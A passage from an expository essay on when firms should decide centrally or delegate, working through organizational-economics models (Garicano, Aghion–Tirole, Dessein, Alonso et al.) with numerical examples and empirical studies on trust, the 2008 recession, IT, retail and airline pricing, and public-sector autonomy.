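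The calculation also assumes that everything changes at the same speed. Moeller and Krishnamachari give the example of two servers whose total workload changes slowly while the difference between their workloads changes fast. If the coherence time were 30 days for the total and three days for the difference, a five-day-old report would keep 72 per cent of its value for deciding how many servers to rent, but less than 4 per cent for deciding how to split them. Headquarters could then decide how many servers to rent and leave the split to the teams.

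Decisions can also be based on a view wider than one unit's but narrower than the whole company's. On a ring of 64 units, Moeller and Krishnamachari changed only how far each decision depended on conditions elsewhere, and the best range of view went from one step in each direction to five. A regional manager may therefore be better placed to make some decisions than either headquarters or the local office.

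The comparison's main limit is that it rules out combining a fresh local reading with an old overview, as people in real firms do every day. Team A's leader can look at both this morning's need and last Friday's report on Team B. On Wednesday, with a coherence time of ten days, using both gives a typical error of about 16 servers, compared with 20 for the local reading alone and more than 22 for the report alone. Using both cannot do worse than using either alone, because the leader can ignore one of them.

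This weakens the case for the centre, because if both teams have the old overview as well as their own news, and both want what is best for the company, they can always copy the decision that headquarters would have made. Late reports alone therefore don't justify deciding centrally, however interdependent the teams are. Headquarters could publish what it knows and let the teams decide. A central decision is justified only if there is some obstacle to sharing the overview, such as secrecy, the time it takes to read, or the risk that the teams will misuse it.

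Reading time also helps explain why the overview is old. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, represents managers as processors with limited capacity and measures both how many a firm needs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives. If one manager needs an hour for each report, 64 reports take 64 hours. If 32 managers read two each and pass on summaries, which others combine in pairs, the job takes about 12 hours. Adding managers can shorten the delay but not eliminate it. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* adds that delay matters because new data keep arriving while the managers are still adding up the old. Foss and Foss had asked why knowledge problems should get worse as firms grow. One answer is that a larger firm has more reports to combine, so decisions at the top rest on older facts.

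Prices can shorten the messages. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, managers of production units and managers of resources exchange prices and demands. The Italian economist Enrico Barone first proposed this procedure, and Lange and Lerner later elaborated it. If the software company charged for servers this way, neither team would need to explain a new feature or a cancelled trial. But finding the right charge may take several rounds, and each round adds to the delay.

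### Passing problems up

When headquarters is short of attention, it can save it by dealing only with problems that others cannot solve. The economist Luis Garicano modeled this in 2000. In his model, production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who may pass the hardest ones further up. Such a hierarchy makes sense when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. If people always knew who had the answer, they would go straight to that person.

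For example, suppose an engineer at the software company faces an average of ten problems a week: five full disks, three wrong settings, 1.5 network faults and half a case of corrupted data. Staying able to solve any one kind takes an engineer an hour a week, while handing a problem to a specialist takes half an hour of the specialist's time. The full disks would take a specialist two and a half hours a week and the wrong settings an hour and a half, so the engineers should learn to fix both themselves. But the network faults would take a specialist only 45 minutes and the corrupted data 15, so it would be wasteful for every engineer to learn to fix them. One specialist can serve nearly 40 engineers.

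Changes in technology can push the decisions either way, as Jensen and Meckling's two retailers found. If a better chat system cuts the specialist's time to 15 minutes per problem, the engineers should stop learning about settings and ask. If a searchable manual instead halves the cost of learning, they should take over the network faults as well. (Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have since modelled AI as a means of moving local knowledge to headquarters.)

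Garicano's model of hierarchy reverses the usual picture of Hayek's man on the spot. Workers at the bottom know how to handle common problems, while specialists above them know how to handle problems that are rare in any one place but occur often enough across the whole company. Workers can consult the specialists, but they handle most problems without them.

The scheme relies on workers noticing when a problem is beyond them, and on one team's problems not affecting another. Team A's need for 20 more servers looks routine to Team A, but meeting it may cause trouble for Team B. Team A won't refer the problem to a manager because it thinks it has solved it.

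### The right to decide and the power to decide

The models so far assume that nobody has a reason to mislead headquarters or put their own interests first. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, introduce conflicting aims. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have the right to reverse any of her subordinate's proposals but approve nearly all of them because she knows too little to choose anything better.

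"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate choosing among several projects that seem alike. At least one project would be a disaster for the boss, and at least one for the subordinate, so anyone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess. The more effort either one puts into searching, the better their chance of learning how every project would turn out. If the boss has formal authority and finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because it still benefits her. He searches for the chance to get that project, so he searches less when she searches harder.

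Let E be the chance that headquarters learns what the projects are worth, e the chance that the team does, and α the value of the team's favourite project as a share of the best project's value. If the best project is worth 100, headquarters can expect 100E + (1 − E)e × 100α when it keeps the decision, and e × 100α + (1 − e) × 100E when it delegates the decision to the team, which follows headquarters' suggestion if it has found nothing itself. Both amounts are before subtracting the cost of headquarters' own search.

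Aghion and Tirole give no figures, but their equations are easy to solve for an invented case. Suppose searching costs headquarters 62.5E² and the team leader 5e². The leader personally gains 9 from the team's favourite project and 9α from the one headquarters prefers.

| Aims and decision right | Headquarters finds out | Team finds out | Net value to headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close aims (α = 0.8), headquarters decides | 53% | 42% | 51 |
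| Close aims, team decides | 19% | 76% | 63 |
| Distant aims (α = 0.4), headquarters decides | 72% | 25% | 42 |
| Distant aims, team decides | 11% | 86% | 35 |

When headquarters and the team have similar aims, delegation makes the team search much harder and saves headquarters most of its own effort. Together, these gains are worth more to headquarters than the control it gives up. When their aims differ widely, the team searches hardest of all, but for projects that headquarters doesn't much want.

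In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision makes a subordinate do less, because a boss who looks into everything leaves the subordinate little reason to search for something new. Aghion and Tirole point out that supervision has the opposite effect when both sides know beforehand what would count as wrong, as with embezzlement. A company would therefore be unwise to apply the model to safety checks.

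A subordinate can gain real authority while the boss keeps the formal right to decide. This happens when the boss has too many subordinates, when the decision is urgent, or when she wants a reputation for stepping in only when it matters. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organization is always somewhat overloaded, in the sense that adding one more subordinate would lower profits if nobody changed their behaviour. Because of this overload, everyone can be sure that the boss will not have time to interfere. A promise to spend her time on something else would not work, because she could break it.

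Good performance measures have a similar effect, because they make the subordinate's proposals more trustworthy and give the superior less reason to check them. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s, when the corporate office managed mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to judge in advance.

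Keeping formal authority with the boss can also discourage her subordinate from sharing information she relies on. If he tells her where to look, she can more easily find a project of her own and overrule his. When their aims are far apart, he will keep quiet, though he would have told her if the decision had been his.

### Asking or delegating

A head office that wants to use a team's knowledge can ask for it and then decide, or let the team decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating is better as long as the conflict between the team's aims and the head office's is not too large relative to the head office's uncertainty.

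Suppose the best number of servers for the company to give Team A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the team's leader knows that number. The leader always wants 10 more, so if the leader decides, Team A always gets 10 too many.

If headquarters asks instead, it can't trust a precise answer, because the leader would add 10, headquarters would subtract 10, and the leader would add more. Headquarters can believe only a vague answer. The leader might say "low" when the best allotment is 30 servers or fewer and "high" when it is more, and headquarters would then give 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the best allotment is exactly 30, the leader wants 40, which is 25 away from both, so either answer suits the leader equally. Below 30 the leader prefers 15, and above 30 the leader prefers 65, so the answers are honest, but they are so coarse that the typical error is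 nearly 18 servers.

So headquarters loses more by asking the leader how many servers the team needs than by letting the team have 10 too many. Once the leader wants 25 too many, headquarters can't believe any answer and can only hand out 50 every time, which gives a typical error of 29. Delegating is still better until the leader wants more than about 29 too many. The comparison uses squared errors, which give large mistakes disproportionate weight.

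Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes headquarters worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This goes against most managers' instincts, and against Foss and Foss's picture of a boss who delegates but can always step in. A team that expects a veto will presumably propose whatever headquarters is likely to accept, so its proposal no longer reflects all that the team knows. In some cases headquarters does better by delegating to an intermediary.

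*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds an exception involving a minister, a senior official and a junior official who has the facts. If the senior official's bias is opposite to the junior's and he filters the junior's reports, the minister can, for some range of conflict, do better by listening than by delegating. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, it makes no difference who has the formal right to decide. The informed side honestly reports its conclusions, though not the observations behind them, and the other side trusts the advice. The informed side therefore gets its way, as it often does in Aghion and Tirole's account.

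### Two divisions that have to fit together

In Dessein's model, headquarters deals with one subordinate. With two, the case for letting headquarters decide is stronger, because it can coordinate what they do. Chandler thought companies needed top managers for this purpose. Alfred Sloan, the long-time head of General Motors, left his divisions in charge of their own affairs and in 1923 set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models the conditions under which Chandler or Sloan would be right.

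Suppose Teams A and B both have to move to a new version of some shared software. Each team has a best date for the move, known only to its own manager, and both lose if they move on different dates. A number δ measures how much a gap between the two dates matters compared with missing a team's own best date. Headquarters cares equally about both teams, while each manager gives a weight λ to their own team's results and 1 − λ to the other's, with λ between one half and one.

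Headquarters can ask both managers and set both dates, or the managers can talk to each other and each set their own. Nobody can commit beforehand to how they will use what they hear, so the managers distort what they report. If δ is 1 and Team A would like to move ten days later than planned while Team B is happy with the plan, headquarters would move Team A six days later and Team B four. If λ is 0.9, Team A's manager wants a bigger shift and would like headquarters to believe Team A's best date is 14 days later than planned. As in Dessein's model, headquarters expects this and learns only a rough range.

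As the teams become more interdependent, managers have more reason to exaggerate to headquarters, because it pays less attention to each team's own best date and more to keeping the dates together. They have less need to exaggerate to each other, since each listens more to the other as a mismatch becomes more harmful. Managers always share more information with headquarters than with each other, but the difference shrinks toward zero as interdependence grows.

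Alonso and colleagues prove that the managers should decide whenever λ is below 17/28, however much coordination matters. At that threshold, a manager gives their own team a little over one and a half times the weight of the other. The managers should also decide when coordination matters little, whatever their bias, so headquarters should decide only when both the bias and the need for coordination are large enough.

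The table, calculated from their formulas, gives the loss beyond what a fully informed headquarters would suffer, as a percentage of the combined variance of the two teams' best dates.

| Bias and need for coordination | Headquarters decides | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, δ = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0.6, δ = 1 | 2.14 | 1.96 |
| λ = 0.6, δ = 5 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| λ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 | 2.07 | 1.21 |
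| λ = 0.9, δ = 1 | 5.39 | 7.84 |
| λ = 0.9, δ = 5 | 6.22 | 7.67 |

Delegation can outperform centralization even when coordination matters greatly, but only by a tiny margin. The choice makes a larger difference in two other cases. Loosely connected teams do considerably worse when headquarters makes their decisions, and self-interested teams that depend on each other do considerably worse when they make their own. A company unsure how biased its managers are would therefore risk more by delegating tightly connected decisions than it could hope to gain.

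Moeller and Krishnamachari find that interdependence favours centralised decisions, while Alonso and colleagues find that it need not. The results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about communication. In the first, local units cannot talk to each other, and headquarters receives honest but outdated reports. In the second, managers can talk to each other, and headquarters receives current but slanted reports. The first model fits a company better if its reports are mainly late, and the second if they are mainly slanted.

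The second model takes as given that managers favor their own divisions. If a company could make its managers care equally about both divisions, it would make no difference who decided. Alonso and colleagues doubt that making managers impartial is usually wise, because a manager who gets no special credit for their own division may not work hard for it. They also assume that headquarters has unlimited time and that the two divisions are equally large. Deimen (2023) studies unequal divisions and finds that letting one of them decide for both can be best. This is often the division with more at stake, but it can also be the one that is better informed.

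### Conditions a company could measure

| Model | Headquarters should decide when | The local unit should decide when |
|---|---|---|
| Moeller and Krishnamachari | Conditions last long compared with the age of reports, and units are strongly coupled | Conditions change fast, and units are weakly coupled |
| Garicano | Problems are rare, hard to learn about and cheap to pass on | Problems are common, easy to learn about and expensive to pass on |
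| Aghion and Tirole | It already knows the subject well, or the unit's aims are distant from its own | The unit's initiative matters, and its aims are close |
| Dessein | The conflict of aims is large compared with what headquarters doesn't know | The conflict is smaller than that |
| Alonso and colleagues | Managers strongly favour their own units, and coordination matters | Managers are only mildly biased, or coordination matters little |

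The conditions in the first two rows are the easiest to measure. Reports are dated, so their age is known. A firm can calculate the coherence time, T, from old records. If the correlation between a team's need on one day and its need five days later is 0.6, T is about ten days. Support tickets show how often each kind of problem comes up and how long a specialist spends on it. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* tests a related model on census data from thousands of American law offices. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that the early evidence has supported this family of models.

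Coupling between units is harder to measure because a company's accounts seldom show how much one unit's choice harms another. A company could vary what it charges teams for servers and see how they respond. It would learn how much the teams value the servers, but little about the harm to other teams when one goes short.

Conflicting aims are the hardest to observe, although three of the five models depend on them. A bonus tied to a division's profit gives some idea of a manager's bias, but hopes of promotion may matter more and don't appear in contracts. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by using questionnaires, finding out whose favor people in the organization seek, and counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates. They warn that the count can mislead, since people who expect a refusal don't ask. Studies of company data therefore rely mostly on managers' accounts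 of who decides, and on rough proxies for the rest.

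## Company data on who decides and how firms perform

An organization chart shows who has the formal right to decide, but not who actually decides. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) tried to measure this real authority by surveying plant managers. In the summer of 2006, their interviewers telephoned managers at almost 4,000 manufacturing firms in 12 countries. The median firm had about 270 employees. The interviewers asked how much a manager could spend on equipment without approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided whether to hire a permanent shop-floor worker, whether to introduce a new product, and how to handle sales and marketing.

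The interviewers scored each of the last three answers from 1, when headquarters decides everything, to 5, when the plant manager has complete power. If a manager mentioned needing a sign-off, the interviewer asked how often headquarters gave it. A manager whom headquarters had never refused scored 4, and one who got approval about 80 per cent of the time scored 3. This method resembles the count of overruled proposals that Aghion and Tirole suggested, and it can mislead in the same way. The researchers put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances, so a firm's success could not influence its score.

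In 72 of the firms, a different interviewer also questioned a manager at a second plant. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51, so about half of the variation is shared across the company. The rest is error or real differences between plants. Random error in the scores usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

Calling a firm "centralized" based on an average over four decisions also hides differences between them. Japanese plant managers, for example, had little say over hiring, because their firms expected to employ people for life, but they had more say over investment.

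### Firms choose their structure

Comparing the profits of firms with high and low scores can mislead badly, because losses can lead a firm to decentralize. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) retell Chandler's account of how this happened at the chemical company DuPont. In 1920 a committee of young managers proposed giving each product line its own management. Senior executives feared losing the efficiency of the existing departments and wanted to send better information to headquarters instead. By 1921 a slump had brought losses on every product except explosives. One executive called for a "dictator" to deal with the crisis, while another wanted the product divisions to adapt for themselves, and in September the company decentralized. Anyone comparing firms that autumn might have blamed DuPont's new structure for the losses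 that had led to it.

Researchers could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that structure doesn't matter because centralized and decentralized firms earn the same profits. If every firm had already picked the structure that suited it, profits might be equal even though each firm would do worse with the other structure.

Researchers have mostly dealt with this in two ways. Some have asked which kinds of firm delegate decisions, assuming that most firms choose sensibly. Others have looked for a sudden change that left firms with a structure chosen for different conditions.

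### New technology and trust

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues took the first approach in *Technology, Information, and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007). In their model, headquarters has only public information about a new technology, while a local manager knows more but may use that knowledge for private ends. The public information comes from other firms' results. If fifty similar factories have installed the same robot, headquarters can judge fairly well whether it will be profitable in the fifty-first without relying on the plant manager. Other firms' results are less useful to a company that is among the first to adopt a technology, or whose industry is so varied that what works in one factory fails in the next. The model predicts that such firms will delegate more, and in data on French and British firms they did.

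On this account, local knowledge becomes general as more firms gain experience, so the case for delegating a particular decision weakens over time, a point Hayek did not discuss. The evidence is only correlational, and firms near the technological frontier probably also employ more skilled people. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found more delegation in plants with more college graduates, so differences in skill could explain part of the pattern.

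Bloom and colleagues were mainly interested in trust, because managers at headquarters may keep a decision if they doubt the person who has the facts. The researchers measured trust by the share of people in the headquarters' region who told the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. Where that share was 12 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the delegation score was 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. Controlling for country, industry, skills and size halved the difference. By that lower estimate, moving a headquarters from Assam in India, where 13 per cent of people trusted most others, to Norrland in Sweden, where 76 per cent did, would raise the score by 0.37 of a standard deviation. Bloom and colleagues call the association large, but it seems modest for such an extreme move, and about four fifths of the variation in delegation was unrelated to country or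 industry.

The pattern of the results supports the explanation more than the size of the effect does. The link with trust was about three times as strong when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant. When they shared a site, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, presumably because a chief executive who can check on the plant in person has less need for trust.

Foreign subsidiaries give a sharper comparison. Surveys have asked Europeans how much they trust people from other countries, and companies tend to give more freedom to subsidiaries in countries their own compatriots trust more. A French company, for example, typically gives more freedom to a subsidiary in Belgium, which the French tend to trust, than to one in Britain. This pattern held across 422 subsidiaries after the researchers controlled for all characteristics of the parent's country and of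 the subsidiary's. Delegation might itself create trust, so they also used only the part of trust that religious similarity predicts, and the link remained. Religious divisions are much older than the firms, so delegation could not have caused them. A shared religion might also make communication easier, although controlling for language, distance, colonial ties and legal tradition made little difference.

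The average firm was also about 30 per cent larger in regions where the trusting share was 12 percentage points higher. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attribute this to the limits on a chief executive's time, since one who can leave decisions to plant managers can run more plants. Larger firms in the survey did delegate more, but only slightly. Doubling the number of employees went with a delegation score 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations higher.

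If they are right, surveys of large companies miss part of the harm from the knowledge problem, because it falls on firms that never became large. Their owners could have found managers with the local knowledge they needed but were afraid to let them use it. Better reporting would not help such firms much, because their difficulty is the agency problem.

### The recession of 2008

If Hayek was right that central plans fail because circumstances change, a sudden upheaval should hurt centralized firms most. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues could test this using the 2008 financial crisis, which arrived before most firms could reorganize.

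Their own model shows why the outcome was not obvious beforehand. It considers a plant manager who sometimes prefers a course that is bad for the firm, and a headquarters that can correct the choice if early results give it away. Keeping control is worth

P(1 − α)k − C

to headquarters, where P is the chance that the results reveal what the manager chose, 1 − α is the chance that the manager prefers the wrong course, k is the loss from taking it, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 60 per cent, 40 per cent, 100 and 15. Keeping control is then worth 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 9. In a turbulent market, poor results may be due to the market instead of the manager. If P falls to 30 per cent, control becomes a burden and costs the firm 3. But a recession can also make bad choices more expensive, since the right course may now be to lay off the manager's own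 staff. If k rises to 200, control is worth 9 again.

Aghion and colleagues matched the 2006 interviews to sales figures for 1,330 firms in ten countries. They also used a survey that the US Census Bureau mailed to factories in 2010, asking whether the plant, headquarters or both made each decision. About 8,800 of those plants had the necessary records. In the American data, employment growth varied more among plants of the same firm when the firm's delegation scores were higher, which suggests that the survey answers reflected how much autonomy plants actually had.

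They measured the severity of the crisis by the change in exports between 2006–07 and 2008–09. For the ten-country firms they used the exports of each firm's industry and country, and for the American plants the exports of the products each plant made. A single medium-sized firm has little influence on either. Where exports fell, the sales of centralized firms shrank by 11.8 per cent a year and those of decentralized firms by 8.2 per cent. Where exports held up, the two groups did equally well. The pattern was almost the same among the American plants, where the decentralized ones had an advantage of 3.5 percentage points.

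The two groups had grown at similar rates before 2008, and the gap between them closed after about five years. Productivity also held up better in decentralized firms, which suggests their managers were not just protecting sales by delaying cuts. The evidence on profits was clear for the American plants but not for the ten-country sample.

Aghion and colleagues tested whether turbulence explained the advantage of decentralization. In American industries, they measured turbulence by product churn, the number of products a plant had added or dropped since the last census divided by the average number it made. A plant that dropped one of its four products and added two others would score 3 ÷ 4.5, or 0.67. Decentralized plants did relatively better in industries where churn had increased more. When the researchers allowed for this, the advantage linked to falling exports shrank by a quarter and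 was no longer statistically significant. In the ten-country data, allowing for the volatility of share prices instead cut the advantage by about a third. They conclude that turbulence explains at least part of the advantage. It may be the smaller part, since most of the estimate remained even when it was no longer significant.

The American data rely on memory, because the 2010 survey asked managers who had made decisions in 2005. Managers whose plants came through the crisis well may have remembered more independence than their plants had. Such a bias cannot explain the ten-country results, because those interviews took place two years before the crash. Both samples also leave out plants or firms without later sales figures, including plants that had closed. If centralized companies were quicker to close hopeless plants, comparing the survivors would not show whether that was wise.

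Lasting differences in company quality are a less likely explanation. The advantage also appeared when the researchers compared plants in the same firm with different amounts of freedom, and it did not appear in the same test on the years before the crisis.

This is the best evidence from company records that delegation is worth more when circumstances change quickly, but it does not show that delegation is better in general. Aghion and colleagues estimate that delegation was associated with faster sales growth only where exports were growing by less than 8 per cent. Two thirds of the ten-country firms were in that position during the recession, compared with only 12 per cent before it. Aghion and colleagues expect delegation to be the wrong choice in many settings, and the firms that were centralized in 2006 may have had good reasons.

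They also estimated how much of the difference in growth between countries after the crisis was due to delegation. The average is 15 per cent, but the figure is almost 100 per cent for France and Japan and almost zero for Britain. The estimate is not very reliable, because the results vary so much between countries and leaving out Sweden doubles the average.

### Software that informs and networks that connect

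Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, separated two kinds of technology that economists had long treated alike: technology that makes it easier to ask someone else, and technology that makes it easier to find the answer oneself. In Garicano's model of hierarchy, the first moves decisions up to superiors and the second moves them down to subordinates. For example, ambassadors lost the power to decide matters of war and peace once they could easily ask the government at home, while a nurse with good diagnostic software can treat many patients who would once have needed a doctor.

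The researchers combined interviews about autonomy in American and European factories with records of the software each factory used. Plant managers made more decisions without headquarters if they had an enterprise resource planning system, which puts a company's orders, stocks, deliveries and machine failures in one database. Production workers made more decisions without their plant manager if they had software for computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups made fewer decisions themselves in factories with an intranet, which makes it easier to ask a superior.

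Firms might install a planning system because they have already decided to delegate. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues therefore also compared factories by their distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier of these systems started, because nearby factories were more likely to have one. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications prices between countries, which depend on regulation. Both comparisons strengthened the results. Distance from Walldorf is an imperfect substitute for an experiment, because factories near south-west Germany may be alike in ways unrelated to software.

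Codification can help plant managers as well as headquarters, because a shared database shows plant managers the company's figures as easily as it shows headquarters the plant's. The researchers' preferred explanation for the finding about planning systems is that local managers had lacked general information and could decide more once they had it. Headquarters may instead have become more willing to delegate once it could check the results, as Aghion and Tirole's argument about performance measures would suggest. Under either explanation, a company can record more of what its people know without taking more decisions away from them. These results do not settle whether a chatbot built on a language model would shift decisions toward plant managers or headquarters, because it combines the two technologies. A plant manager can consult it, and headquarters can use it to digest the plant's reports.

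### One price in every store

Price records give more direct evidence of what a central decision leaves out. In *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019) studied close to 50,000 products in 17,184 American stores from 81 chains. They found that the same product often sold at quite different prices at the same time, even within one local market.

Stores within a single chain show much less of this variation. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price everywhere, although their customers' incomes and the local competition vary widely. They estimated how strongly each store's customers respond to prices, then calculated what the chain would earn if every store charged its own most profitable price. The median chain was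 giving up about $16 million a year.

A calculation helps to explain why chains accept this. Suppose an item costs a chain $2. In one store, a 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 3 per cent, and the most profitable price is $3. In another, the same rise cuts sales by 2 per cent, and the most profitable price is $4. If the chain charges $3.50 in both stores and sells equal amounts at that price, it earns only about 4 per cent less on the item than it would with two prices. Profit falls only slightly when a price is a little above or below the best one, so headquarters can ignore a real difference between its stores at a moderate cost.

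The estimate of $16 million in forgone profit rests on sales records that headquarters could have analysed itself, so the chains could have set different prices for different stores without delegating pricing to store managers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point to managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image as explanations, both of which people in the industry often mentioned. The forgone profit therefore shows that a company may fail to use even the local knowledge it has already recorded. Any profit lost by ignoring knowledge that never reaches the records, such as a manager's sense that a rival down the road is about to close, would be additional.

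The estimate could also be too high. One store's records may be too noisy to show how its customers respond to the price of one product, and a chain that starts to vary its prices may provoke competitors into doing the same. Differences in average prices between chains broadly matched what the calculation recommended, so the chains seem to have understood their customers overall and lost money mainly on the differences between neighbourhoods.

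### One price from several departments

At a large American airline, different departments know different things about the same flight. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the company's internal data and models, describes how network planning, pricing and revenue management each supply some of the inputs to a fare. A formula called Expected Marginal Seat Revenue then combines them.

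Formulas of this type compare the revenue from selling a seat now with the expected revenue from holding it for later. Suppose a flight has one seat left, a tourist will pay $100 today, and the top fare set by the pricing department is $300. Under the formula, the airline holds the seat if the chance of selling it later at $300 is above one third. If revenue management forecasts a 50 per cent chance but the true chance is 30 per cent, the airline turns down $100 for a seat worth $90 on average. Correcting the forecast gains $10. But if late travellers would have been just as likely to pay $600, the seat was worth $180 on average, and the airline could not earn that by improving the forecast while the top fare stayed at $300.

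An earlier version of *Organizational Structure and Pricing* reports that the airline's forecasts were persistently biased and that its prices ignored how the fare for one product affects demand for another. The departments also failed to allow properly for each other's biases. Correcting one department's biases alone had little effect on the market.

Hortaçsu and colleagues found that the airline's prices were inconsistent with a single rational decision-maker but made sense once they accounted for which department supplied which input. Splitting the decision lets specialists work on the parts they understand, much as Hayek would recommend. But the decisions are tightly interdependent, because the best fare depends on the forecast and the number of seats, and nobody is in a position to see how the departments' errors combine.

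When the researchers simulated the fares that a perfectly coordinated airline would charge, total welfare, which counts passengers as well as the company, was lower than under the existing split between departments. An airline can gain from coordinating its departments by charging some passengers more, so a structure that seems wasteful to headquarters may still be better for passengers.

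## Experiments that moved decisions up or down

The airline chose to split its pricing between departments, and the firms in the surveys chose how much to delegate. An experiment can leave that choice to chance. The software company, for example, could toss a coin every Monday to decide whether headquarters or the teams would divide the servers that week. Over enough weeks, both arrangements would face about the same number of cancelled trials, with the same engineers, so a lasting difference in results would have to come from who divided the servers.

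Few organizations let researchers randomly assign who makes decisions. Economists have otherwise had to rely on changes in government rules or differences in managers' habits, which leave more room for other explanations.

### Officials who gained a decision

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by the economists Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, studied about 600 officers who buy everyday supplies for public offices in Punjab, Pakistan. An officer picks the goods and the supplier, but a second official, the monitor, has to approve the purchase. The Punjab government let the researchers give some officers, chosen at random, more freedom from the monitors. Those officers paid about 9 per cent less than the others, without buying worse goods.

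The extra freedom helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment will probably charge more, and an officer can do little about that by bargaining harder. Bandiera and colleagues also offered some officers performance pay, which had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases without delay.

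Kala (2024) points out in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* that Punjab had two agency problems, because the officers and the monitors both worked for the government and either could have aims of their own. Jensen and Meckling assumed that conflicting aims cause greater losses the further down a decision moves. In Punjab the monitors caused some of the losses, so moving decisions down could reduce them.

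Kala's own study concerns much bigger decisions, in companies owned by India's central government. Their boards used to need approval for large investments from a committee that included officials from the ministry in charge. From 1997, a company that had made a profit three years running and had a positive net worth could apply for more autonomy. Its board could then invest up to a limit, set up joint ventures, and run its own training and early-retirement schemes, and only had to notify the government.

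This is a natural experiment, in which a researcher uses a rule that somebody else introduced for other reasons instead of assigning companies at random. The government may have given autonomy to the most promising companies, so comparing them with the rest would be misleading. Kala instead compared 89 companies that already met the conditions before the programme began with 76 that did not, whether or not they later received autonomy. Three quarters of the 89 eventually received it.

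The table gives the change in the first group relative to the second. The longest period covered is 1997 to 2009. The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of each estimate.

| Outcome | Change | Standard error | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added (billion rupees) | +5.4 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Capital (billion rupees) | +11.0 | 3.9 | 22.6 |
| Wage bill (billion rupees) | +0.76 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
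| Markup of price over cost | +2.3 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Chance of building staff housing (percentage points) | −14.5 | 6.8 | 15.2 |
| Productivity index | −0.23 | 0.19 | −0.44 |

Value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, power and fuel, roughly doubled from its level before the programme. The companies grew because their managers spent more on investment and labour. They did not become measurably more productive, and they charged customers more relative to cost. They also cut back on housing for employees, which the government valued more than the managers did.

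These results support Hayek less than the growth in value added suggests. In Kala's model of the programme, the manager knows more than the ministry about costs and markets, but also cares less about dividends and housing. Either difference would make an independent manager invest more. If the main gain had come from better knowledge of where to invest, productivity should probably have risen too. The programme may simply have let managers spend the company's money according to their own priorities instead of the ministry's.

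Kala found larger gains in companies that had paid a dividend in every profitable year before the programme. She takes those dividends as a sign that the ministry had been prevailing over the managers. Value added rose by 6.8 billion rupees in these companies and by 3.6 billion in the others. But these companies were also bigger, and as a share of average value added the gains were nearly the same, at 55 and 52 per cent. The gains in capital differed more, at 55 and 32 per cent.

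Company size also raises a doubt about the main comparison, because the companies that qualified early were much larger than the rest and would have gained more rupees even if every company had grown at the same percentage rate. But Kala found no gap opening up between the groups in the five years before the programme, and the companies that qualified but never received autonomy did no better than those that had not qualified. There was also no sign of higher director turnover or a change in ownership, so the same people seem to have behaved differently once they no longer needed permission.

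### Recruiters who overruled a test

A recruiter who has interviewed an applicant has the sort of local knowledge that Hayek had in mind. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how recruiters used this knowledge when 15 companies introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential, but it resembled data entry or answering calls. The test was an online questionnaire about skills, personality and likely reactions to situations at work. Its supplier had compared earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and used the results to rate each new applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

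The main outcome was how long new workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive. The test reached different workplaces at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workplaces that had it with those that did not yet have it. Workers hired with the test stayed about a quarter longer.

They then measured how often each recruiter went against the ratings. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. That counts as two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens. The maximum is six, which would happen if the recruiter hired both yellows ahead of all three greens. The recruiter's exception rate is therefore two out of six, or one third. The average rate in the data was 22 per cent.

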